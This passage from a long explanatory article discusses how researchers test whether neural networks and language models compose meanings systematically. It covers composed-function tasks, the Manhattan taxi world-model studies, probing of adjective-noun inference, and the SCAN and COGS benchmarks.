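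What they have in common need not be grammar, though. The additive and constant programs are tiny, yet they handle 10¹⁴ sentences. The argument from size rules out lists but not shortcuts like these, which a tester can rule out only by asking questions that the shortcuts would get wrong. A real model may also combine methods, using stored answers for familiar cases and some kind of rule for the rest.

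### Two routes to a correct answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for such a mixture in 18 two-step tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, f takes a word to its opposite and g translates the result into Spanish, so "bogus" goes to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, f takes a film to its director and g takes the director to a year of birth, so *Cape Fear* goes to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. Other tasks involve arithmetic, capital cities and company headquarters. The prompt gives ten inputs with their final answers and then a new input. It doesn't include the intermediate step, so the model may reach the answer in any way.

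Khandelwal and Pavlick first checked whether a model that can do both steps separately can also do them together. Often it can't. These are the failure rates on the combined task for examples where the model got every separate step right, over four of the tasks with 100 examples each:

| Model | Combined task failed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
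| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger models do better, but the gains shrink as size increases. The instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before they answered, which helped o4-mini far more than DeepSeek-R1.

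Part of the models' difficulty is recognising the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", larger size and reasoning reduced the failure rate more than they did without it, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing the gap. The gap may now be smaller, because far more capable models have appeared since those in the table, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

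A tester therefore can't assume that a model which passes on the parts will pass on the whole. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined whether a model that gets the combined answer right goes through the intermediate step. They worked mainly with a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters and used a method called the logit lens. This method applies the model's final step, which scores every possible next token, to vectors from earlier layers. It shows which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there. If "authentic" ranks high in the middle layers and "auténtico" overtakes it later, the model probably found the opposite first and then translated it.

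They saw this in the antonym task, but in the film task they found no sign of the director before the year of birth appeared. Even among tasks with the same arithmetic structure, whether the intermediate number showed up could depend on whether the first step was to add 10 or 100. In 82% of individual examples, the intermediate answer was either prominent or almost absent.

Across tasks, a straight-line fit on accuracy predicted 22% of the variation in how visible the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.22), so a model's success on a task is only weak evidence of which route it took.

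The association with the geometry of the model's vectors was much stronger, at 0.65. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single arrow that leads from the vector of any input to the vector of its final answer. The better a single arrow fitted the whole task, the less visible the intermediate answer was. They suggest that the model treats a task that one arrow fits well as one familiar relation, much as someone might know that a film goes with a year without thinking of its director.

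Both correlations rest on only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six. With so few tasks, an r² of 0.22 could easily arise by chance. In four other models, the r² for accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, while the association with geometry remained strong, averaging 0.66 across the models. A single arrow may also fit the film task partly because the vectors for different years are similar. An arrow that always led to roughly the middle of the years would then fit quite well without leading to the right year for any particular film.

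The model may still compute the director when the logit lens doesn't show one, because the lens finds information only in the form that the last layer uses, and a network can store it in other forms. A second decoding method gave broadly similar results, but with an r² of 0.30 for geometry. Some of the correct years might also be lucky guesses, since a film's date suggests roughly when its director was born.

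Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers moved vectors between tasks. They took the vector in which the intermediate answer was most visible from a run of the antonym-to-German task and inserted it into a run of the antonym-to-Spanish task. If the vector stands for "practical", say, and the model uses it as such, the answer should change to the Spanish for "practical". In examples where the intermediate answer had been visible, the measure of support for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while support for the predicted Spanish word rose by 0.20. Support for the German word rose by 0.24, so the vector seems to have carried something about the German task as well. The intervention was much better at suppressing the original answer than at producing the predicted one, but it had clearly less effect in examples without a visible intermediate answer.

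Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that language models use both compositional and direct processing. Even if a model gets every answer right on a task that an analyst can write as g(f(x)), it may not compute the answers that way.

### A map of Manhattan

A tester without access to the vectors can still learn more by asking harder questions. The best-known example is *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the usual type of network for language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The models never saw a map, but a correct map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, would explain all the routes.

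A common test of whether such a model has learned the map checks whether the next turn it proposes is possible. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns. A move is legal as long as the column isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board.

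They therefore tested sequences of turns. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. They call this compression. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations should be possible after only one of them, and the model should distinguish these. Both tests matter because the constant scorer from the sentiment test would do well on a test of sameness alone.

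They trained models on shortest routes, on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks. In this table, 1 is a perfect score:

| Training routes | Next turn is possible | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with changed lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

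All the models scored close to perfect on predicting the next turn, though those scores are rounded. Their scores on the stricter tests differed widely. The model trained on random walks distinguished different places almost perfectly but failed to treat many pairs of equivalent routes alike.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that best fit each model's routes. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan, so a few mistakes on a correct map would not explain these distortions. Detours also exposed the models' inaccurate maps. The model trained on shortest routes normally produced a valid route 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it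 ranked lowest, that fell to 66%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 6%.

The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. The tests establish that the models' routes don't fit together as a correct map would require, but they don't establish whether the models contained an incoherent map. A later study found that one of the models didn't contain one.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the random-walk model's vectors at one layer. To check that the model uses this information, they changed its vectors to represent the taxi as next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then led to the destination in at least one example. They also inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model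 a turn, and looked at which intersection became more active. It was the correct neighbour in 77% of cases, and the correct neighbour was among the top five in 93%.

The model has a fairly accurate map but sometimes gets the taxi's position on it wrong. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping vectors in a small space. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model proposes a turn that is possible there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never occurs in the training data. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made impossible turns much less likely.

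Beckmann and colleagues also checked the compression test, using 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection, including 94 pairs that fail the test. In every pair, the model's vectors gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the taxi correctly at the end of nearly all the routes. The test seems to have measured how prone the model is to errors on the rest of the journey, more than whether it represents the two routes as reaching the same place.

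These results are for the model trained on random walks, which did best of the three on the stricter tests. The models trained on shortest routes may well have worse maps. In the random-walk model, the easy test's result happened to match the model's internals, while the stricter test's result suggested the wrong fault. The stricter test still better predicted how the model would handle detours.

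Training can also directly encourage a more orderly internal state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens, so training it to predict the next one does not particularly encourage it to summarise the past in one place. They trained models to predict both the next token and their own next hidden representation. They prove that a model that does both perfectly must have a vector at each step containing everything from the past that helps predict the future. On the taxi data, this training produced a more coherent reconstructed map. Two models can therefore predict the next turn about equally well but organise information differently.

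*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of behavioural test, which examines how a model learns something new. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets. A model that had learned Newton's laws should learn this easily, since the forces follow from the same quantities as the orbits. The transformer predicted the forces badly, and the formula that best described its answers was nonsensical and changed with the data used. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat different positions alike when they allowed the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a related pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same possible turns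 have similar vectors.

The orbit experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having Newtonian mechanics in a form it can readily apply to a new task. The taxi studies make the experiment weaker evidence that the model contains nothing like Newtonian mechanics.

### When behaviour is good evidence

It is still reasonable to infer structure from behaviour. Scientists regularly infer things they can't observe, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did so when they argued from systematic behaviour to structured representations. This kind of reasoning is usually called inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do.

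The argument is most convincing when the evidence is varied. For example, a model might learn a new name from a single sentence, as in Evans's test, and then use it correctly as subject and object with every kind of verb, answer questions about who did what, translate the sentences, and draw the right inferences from them. The hypothesis that the model has a reusable representation of the name and can put it in different roles would explain all of this. A sceptic would have to propose a separate shortcut for each task and explain why the shortcuts all give answers that agree.

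How much a single pass adds depends on what the rival explanation predicts. Let H be the hypothesis that the model has structured parts and R some rival. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H | pass) / P(R | pass) = [P(pass | H) / P(pass | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)].

The last factor is how plausible the two hypotheses were before the test, and the middle factor is what the test contributes. Suppose a model with structured parts would pass 95% of the time. If the rival would pass only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of H over R by 95. But the additive scorer is certain to pass pairwise systematicity. Against that rival the factor is 0.95, so a perfect score slightly favours the rival, and running the same test on another hundred million pairs would not change that.

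Vegner and colleagues insist that a test must require the ability it is meant to measure. If a weaker ability is enough to pass, neither passing nor failing is evidence about systematic representations. In an example they give from animal research, an animal sees two red shapes and has to choose between two blue shapes and a pair with one red and one blue. Researchers took choosing the blue pair as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied each set of items was, which doesn't require comparing one item with another.

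The researchers who first used the task had no reason to consider this rival, which illustrates the main weakness of arguing to the best explanation: the best one anyone has thought of may still be wrong. For language models, the rivals have to include memory of similar sentences, and a tester who doesn't know the training data can seldom say how likely that is. They should also include mixtures, since Khandelwal and Pavlick found two routes in a single model. A model that uses stored answers for common words and a rule for rare ones would perform the same on the test as a model that uses the rule throughout.

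Correct answers to many new combinations can support the claim that a model reuses parts and keeps track of their roles. But they can't show that the parts are the kind of symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, because a model that used Smolensky's vectors for items and roles could give the same answers. Millière and Buckner call performance defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn it. They recommend strengthening it through controlled experiments with new material and interventions on the network itself.

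A researcher who infers systematic representations from a model's systematic behaviour also can't use that model as evidence that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right in the 1988 dispute. Vegner and colleagues note that a model that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and the researcher has already assumed that no such model exists.

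## What a failed test shows

A model that fails a well-made test may lack structured representations, or it may have them and still give the wrong answer. Linguists describe the second case using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. For example, someone who can't follow a long sentence in a noisy room still knows English grammar.

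Vegner and colleagues compare models that fail a test to children, who may have an ability but not show it because they are distracted or uninterested. Their example is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Jean Piaget noticed that young babies don't search for a toy after an adult covers it with a cloth, and concluded that they don't yet understand this. But searching also requires a baby to plan and carry out a reach. In 1991, Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos avoided that requirement by measuring only how long babies looked. At about three and a half months, babies looked longer when a tall carrot passed behind a screen and didn't appear in a window where it should have been visible.

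That didn't end the debate, since a baby may look longer because something about the display is odd, without expecting anything in particular. Vegner and colleagues say the debate remains unresolved because it is hard to find a task that measures object permanence properly.

### What can come between a representation and an answer

The format of the prompt can be an obstacle for a language model. In *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022) gave older models such as BERT two solved examples and a third to complete. For instance, a model might read that a big car is a "good" example of a car and a "poor" example of a big vehicle, then have to fill in "good" or "poor" for a vehicle. Scores changed with the template and the words used as labels. When the labels were "positive" and "negative",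 the models tended to choose "negative".

Another obstacle is answer bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. When both solved examples had the same label, Bertolini and colleagues' models tended to repeat it. The largest RoBERTa model scored 99.4 out of 100 on adjectives like "red", where every inference in the test is valid and repeating the label is always right. It scored 41.4 on adjectives like "small", where one of the three inferences fails.

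A model may also fail a test because an early layer represents who loves whom but later layers compute the answer from something cruder, such as which words occur. Vegner and colleagues warn that this problem becomes more worrying as systems grow more modular, because a single unsystematic component before the output is enough to make the output unsystematic.

### Adjectives and nouns in twelve models

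Dhar and colleagues looked for such a gap by testing both the answers and the hidden representations of the same models. They used four model families, LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2, and three variants of each: a base model, the same model after further training to follow instructions (instruction tuning), and a larger model. The models have 2 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. They are small and old by current standards, and two of the families specialise in code, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading models.

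The task with red cars and small elephants uses PLANE, a dataset that Bertolini and colleagues built. A second dataset, AddOne, has pairs of sentences that differ by one adjective, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first. The third, CompComb, has 45 handmade triples such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and the model must choose which compound is closer in meaning to "coat".

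For AddOne and PLANE, the researchers asked each question in two ways and averaged the results. In one, the model wrote its choice. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. For CompComb, they averaged over three prompts. These are the scores, out of 100:

| Model | AddOne (F1) | PLANE (F1) | CompComb (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
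| LLaMA-2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
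| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

Dhar and colleagues found that instruction tuning and larger size often lowered scores on AddOne and CompComb, though both usually make models more capable. They conclude that making a model more capable in general doesn't reliably make it better at compositional tasks.

### Scores that a fixed answer would produce

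Five of the twelve models score exactly 33.33 on PLANE, and three score exactly 78.49 on AddOne. Different models rarely get identical scores on hundreds of questions unless they are all doing something very simple.

The scores for these two datasets are weighted F1 scores. For each class of answer, precision is the share of the model's answers in that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. The F1 score of a class is

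F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the weighted score averages the two classes in proportion to their size. Suppose a model gives one answer to every question, and that answer is right for a share p of them. For that class, precision is p and recall is 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The other class has an F1 of 0. The weighted score is therefore

p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p).

If the two classes are equally large, p is ½ and the score is ⅓, or 33.33.

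AddOne is much less balanced. Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most "babies" are "little" and most "problems" are "huge"*, which introduced the dataset, say that the second sentence doesn't follow in roughly 85% of pairs. Their test set has 387 pairs. If 330 of these are non-entailments, a model that always answers "not entailed" scores 78.49. With one pair more or fewer, it would score 78.86 or 78.13. (Dhar and colleagues describe the test set as having 510 pairs, but no whole number out of 510 gives 78.49, so they probably used the set of 387.)

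PLANE's balance is harder to check because Hugging Face's *PLANE Out-of-Distribution Sets* gives the approximate size of the test sets but not the number of items with each label. Dhar and colleagues' test set has 2,016 items, and a fixed answer scores 33.33 only if exactly half of them are entailments. The labelling rules don't produce that split by themselves. All three inferences hold for adjectives like "red", two for those like "small", and one for those like "fake", since a fake gun is a fake weapon but neither a gun nor a weapon. With equal numbers of each kind of adjective, two-thirds of the items would be entailments, and a fixed answer would score 53.33 or 16.67. So either somebody balanced the test set by label, or adjectives like "fake" are unusually common in it.

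The scores could also be ordinary accuracy. With equal numbers of each kind of adjective, a model that always answered "not entailed" would be right 33.33% of the time, and the paper's text refers to average accuracy, although its table labels the scores F1. However, a score such as 35.35 doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 2,016, even as an average of two runs, so F1 fits better. Either way, the models that scored 33.33 almost certainly gave the same answer every time, though a program that misread their replies could also have produced the pattern.

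When a model always gives the same answer, the test can't show whether the model is unable to tell the cases apart or a bias is hiding that ability. LLaMA-2's base model scored 78 on AddOne, no better than a program that always answers no, so its drop to 18 after instruction tuning doesn't show that it lost a skill. No model beat that program on AddOne, and none reached 50 on PLANE, the score expected from random guessing.

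The lowest AddOne scores suggest the opposite bias, toward answering "entailed". A model that gave that answer to a random 95% of the pairs would score about 12, close to the larger Qwen model's 12.62. Instruction tuning may simply have changed which answer some models favour.

The direction of the inferences may also have lowered the scores. AddOne's labels are for adding an adjective. For example, "He underwent an operation" doesn't imply "He underwent a successful operation". But Dhar and colleagues define the task as removing an adjective, and in their example "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record". If their prompts also removed adjectives while the labels stayed the same, a model that rightly accepted every such inference would score about 4. The paper doesn't print its prompts, so this is only a possibility.

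The researchers could look for an ability behind the fixed answers without running new prompts, because the second way of asking already gave them the probability of each answer. A model that always prefers "not entailed" may still prefer it less strongly for "A red car is a red vehicle" than for "A small elephant is a small animal". Ranking the items by the strength of this preference removes the effect of the overall bias. If the preference were weakest for the true entailments, the model would be distinguishing them from the false ones despite giving the same answer to both.

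### How much the probes add

Dhar and colleagues then took hidden representations from every fifth layer. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained linear probes to predict the right answer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was more similar to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". The results were above a random baseline for all models and layers, and much steadier across variants than the models' answers. For AddOne and PLANE, they were usually highest in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but don't consistently express it in their answers. They acknowledge that probing doesn't establish whether a model uses what it encodes.

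The comparison is also uneven because a probe learns from labelled examples. AddOne has 4,481 for training and PLANE about 60,000. A prompted model has only the prompt to indicate what counts as a right answer, and some of the labels are unusual. In PLANE, "A small mouse is a small animal" counts as not entailed, because the rule for "small" leaves out what people know about mice. A probe can learn this rule from the examples, while a prompted model may give the sensible answer, yes, and be marked wrong.

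A probe could do well on AddOne by recognising the adjective, without combining it with anything. Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that choosing the usual label for each adjective gives 92% accuracy, almost as good as people. "Above random" is also an easy standard on this test. If the random baseline is a coin toss, it scores about 57, far below the 78 for always answering no. On CompComb, the vectors for "coat" and "trenchcoat" may be similar just because the words occur in similar texts.

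The study therefore gives stronger evidence of a mismatch between answers and vectors than of a hidden compositional ability. The answers mostly measure bias, and the probes could succeed even if the vectors encoded something much simpler than composition.

### Variables that a network infers but doesn't use

Artificial tasks give clearer evidence, because researchers know exactly what a network must infer. In one such study, Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, each task is a hidden rule that turns 16 numbers into one. A small network computes the rule, and its weights W are a mixture of six fixed sets of weights, called modules:

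W = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₆θ₆.

The θs are the modules, and the zs specify how to combine them for a particular task. A transformer receives some inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output it must predict. The researchers left certain combinations of modules out of the training data and used them for testing.

The transformer predicted well for familiar combinations and badly for new ones. Yet a linear probe trained only on familiar combinations could recover the recipes for new ones from the transformer's vectors. The transformer had inferred what was in each mixture but didn't compute the right output from it.

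Kobayashi and colleagues then trained another transformer with an added hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. This model had to pass its information about the task to the hypernetwork, which built a small network and applied it to the new input. It succeeded on the new combinations.

The hypernetwork model was trained separately, and its extra component did the step that the first transformer had failed to learn, so its success doesn't show that the first transformer had the competence all along. Further tests suggest that the first transformer had never relied on the modules. It did modestly well on rules with random weights unrelated to the modules, while the hypernetwork model failed completely. When the researchers changed the training data so that some modules never occurred together with the others, the hypernetwork model got much worse at new combinations,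 while the plain transformer was almost unaffected. Kobayashi and colleagues show that a transformer could in principle carry out the full solution, but training had led to a less general one.

Separating the two steps isn't always enough. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues made a transformer compress its examples into one short vector before it processed the new input. In most tasks, a linear probe could read the right variables from this vector, but the model did no better than an ordinary transformer under unfamiliar conditions. Both models failed on the regression tasks, where the new inputs were spread three times as widely as in training. When the researchers replaced the second step with the correct formula, the model solved most tasks.

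This locates the fault in the step from the variables to the answer. It doesn't show that the model could have taken that step, because the researchers took it instead. Similarly, a student who can write down the right equation but needs a calculator to solve it has only part of the ability.

Later work shows that the 2024 failure was not a fixed limit of ordinary networks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained such networks on similar mixtures and found that they handle new combinations once they are large enough and their training data cover enough of the possible tasks. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, report a similar effect of scale in transformers.

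Redhardt and colleagues also looked inside the networks that failed. In one version of the experiment, they gave the networks the recipe as part of the input, so the networks didn't have to infer it. A linear probe could still recover the recipe from the deeper layers of the networks that succeeded, but not from those of the networks that failed. Across network sizes and ways of presenting the task, the probe's accuracy closely tracked success on new combinations (r² between 0.84 and 0.93).

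These failures look quite different from the one that Kobayashi and colleagues found. A probe on the input would have decoded the recipe perfectly in every network, including those that lost it a few layers later. Anyone who claims that a failing model has the information therefore has to show that it is still present in the layers that compute the answer.

### When an excuse counts as evidence

Someone who claims that a model has a hidden competence can always explain away a failed test. They can blame a confusing prompt if the model fails with one prompt, or interference from a later layer if it fails with ten. If they excuse every failure this way, no result can count against the claim.

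It can't gain support from the model's answers either. If H is again the hypothesis that the model has structured parts, and R is now that it has none, a failure leaves the odds between them unchanged only if

P(fail | H) = P(fail | R).

If competent models would fail a test just as often as incompetent ones, they would also pass it just as often. A defender who makes this claim therefore can't count any pass as evidence of competence either.

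Some failures are hard to explain by the format of the test. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network to work out small invented languages, in which words stand for coloured discs or for operations such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. Its answers were strings of discs, so neither an unfamiliar format nor a preference for "yes" or "no" can explain the errors.

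To make an excuse testable, the defender has to name the obstacle and predict what will happen when a tester removes it. GPT-5.4's trouble with stacked negations is a fairly good example. If the model lacked room for intermediate steps, letting it reason at length should help, and it did. If bias explains the fixed answers on PLANE, the model's probabilities should still rank the true entailments above the rest.

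A change meant to remove an obstacle must not also supply the missing ability, so further training is a doubtful remedy. Bertolini and colleagues found that BERT did poorly on PLANE when prompted but generalised well to new test sets after training on the dataset. That training may have taught BERT how to express something it already knew, or it may have taught it how the adjectives work. One check is to give the same training to a network with random weights. If that network does just as well, BERT's success is not evidence of what it knew beforehand. Another check is to train BERT on a few adjectives, just enough to teach the format, and test it on others that behave differently.

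Repeated failure under such conditions would count heavily against hidden competence. Suppose that, once the named obstacle is removed, a competent model would still fail 20% of the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time. Each failure then multiplies the odds of competence by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Three failures, each after the removal of a different obstacle, would reduce the odds to about one-ninetieth of their original value if the failures are independent. They would not be independent if one unknown obstacle caused all three. A defender of the model's competence may still propose such an obstacle, but that proposal would need its own test.

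A probe might still find the relevant information in the model after all these failures. But if no change of prompt, correction for bias or intervention on the vectors makes that information affect an answer, the information fails Millière and Buckner's criterion for a representation, and there is even less reason to call it a competence.

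## Testing models whose training data are known

A model's correct interpretation of "Mary loves John" is weak evidence of systematicity if the sentence was in its training text. Researchers who train a network themselves can avoid this problem because they know every sentence in its training data. They can leave certain combinations of words out of that data and then test the network on them.

Holding a sentence out of the training data isn't enough to test systematicity, because its words may have appeared in all the same positions in other sentences. In 1994, Robert Hadley defined three levels of systematicity that take this into account. Vegner and colleagues explain these levels and use them to grade existing tests.

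A learner shows *weak systematicity* if it can understand new sentences in which every word is in a position it had in training. For example, a learner trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should understand "Mary loves John". The sentence is new, but the learner has already seen Mary as a subject and John as an object.

*Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences with one clause inside another, such as "Jim saw the girl who loves John". The structures must be familiar, and each word in the inner clause must have appeared in the same position in some simple sentence.

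*Strong systematicity* is the ability to handle a word in a position where the learner has never seen it, in simple sentences or inner clauses. A learner that has seen "Mary" only as an object, in sentences like "John loves Mary" and "Jim loves Mary", needs strong systematicity to understand "Mary loves John". Hadley considers this level the closest to what people do.

The weak and strong examples use the same test sentence, "Mary loves John", and differ only in their training sentences. A tester who doesn't know the training data therefore can't tell which level a test requires.

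### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that the learner has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands, so a researcher can list every command a network has and hasn't seen.

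Lake and Baroni divided the language's commands into training and test sets in three different ways, then trained and tested recurrent networks on each division. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each case and the level that Vegner and colleagues think the test requires.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% | Weak |
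| Those with up to 22 actions | Those with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | At least quasi |
| "Jump" on its own, and all commands without "jump" | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% | Strong, but without inner clauses |

The random test is easier than it looks. Lake and Baroni also trained a network on only 2% of the commands, and it still got 54% of the others right. But every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred somewhere in the training data, about eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join parts it had already seen.

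Some of the errors on the length test came from ending the output at the wrong point. When the researchers supplied the best network with the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The "jump" test is the closest to Evans's idea of introducing a new name in a single sentence, and the networks almost always failed it. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) points out that the result depends on which command is held back. When it was "turn left", Lake and Baroni's best network got 90.3% right. The networks had also seen the action LTURN in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", but they had seen JUMP only by itself.

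The networks had little evidence that "jump" is a verb, apart from its use as a one-word command. Only action words can be one-word commands in SCAN, so Bastings and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say that nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is a verb. When they added a single longer command with "jump" to the training data, the accuracy of one of their networks rose from under 1% to about 71%. Lake and Baroni's network stayed at 0.1% with the same addition, so missing evidence explains some of the failures but not all.

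*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which a network must translate into logical formulas. The training data leave 21 types of systematic gap. For example, a network may see a noun only as a subject and then have to handle it as an object. Or it may see phrases like "on the plate" attached only to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and then have to translate "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase belongs to the subject. Other types require the passive form of a verb seen only in the active, or clauses nested more deeply than in any training sentence. The networks translated 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but only 16% to 35% of sentences that fell into the gaps.

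Vegner and colleagues think that all these types require strong systematicity, but the types are not equally hard. Eighteen of the 21 are lexical: a familiar word appears in a new place within a familiar structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes solving these as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three types require a new structure. A network could therefore reach Hadley's highest level on most of COGS with a method that never builds an unfamiliar structure.

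### Scores that changed for other reasons

Researchers soon found that they could raise scores on these tests without making a network any more systematic. A network that writes a sequence of actions normally uses its last action to help choose the next one. When Bastings and colleagues removed that connection, one network's accuracy on the "turn left" test rose from 59% to 91%.

Cutting the connection didn't hurt performance because SCAN hardly requires a network to keep track of its earlier output. A network can do well by moving a pointer along the command and translating word by word, with some counting for "twice" and "thrice". Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the network had to turn actions back into a command. Four left turns in a row can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so a network that has written "turn opposite left" must keep track of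 that to add "twice". On the reversed "turn left" test, cutting the connection lowered accuracy from 56% to 17%.

The format of the answers can also affect the score. COGS represents "A balloon was drawn by Emma" with a formula in which the balloon is x₁ and the act of drawing is x₃, because "balloon" and "drawn" are at positions 1 and 3 in the sentence, counting from zero. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is therefore x₁. But in the training data, a noun with an addition like "on the table" always came after a subject and a verb, so its number was always higher. A network might understand the new sentence and still write the wrong number.

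*ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three such details of the format that strongly affect the results. Its revised version removes unnecessary symbols from the formulas, separates the effect of sentence length from that of depth, and weakens the link between a word's position and its number. Although the formulas mean the same as before, Vegner and colleagues report that the types of network Kim and Linzen had tested did much better on new structures, so the original low scores were partly due to how words were numbered.

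The choice of test affects which model looks best. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) measures concurrence, how closely two tests agree when comparing the same models. SCAN's length test had a concurrence of only 0.22 with SCAN's "jump" test and 0.01 with a length test made from COGS, although both length tests are meant to measure how well models handle longer sequences. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because tests that nearly every model fails can't rank models reliably. Still, a researcher who reports a single test can't assume that another test meant to measure the same ability would favour the same model.

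### Practising composition

Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting its data, not for recombining words. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network specifically to recombine words, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. In meta-learning, a network works through many small learning problems and so gets better at learning from the examples in a new one.

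Each problem, or episode, is one of the small languages of coloured discs mentioned earlier, with four invented words for colours and three for functions. In one language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" triples the disc before it, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

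The network, a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters, was given up to 14 solved examples and a new string of words, and had to produce the corresponding discs. It was trained on 100,000 episodes with different rules. Its weights were fixed during the test, so it had to infer the new language from the examples in its input.

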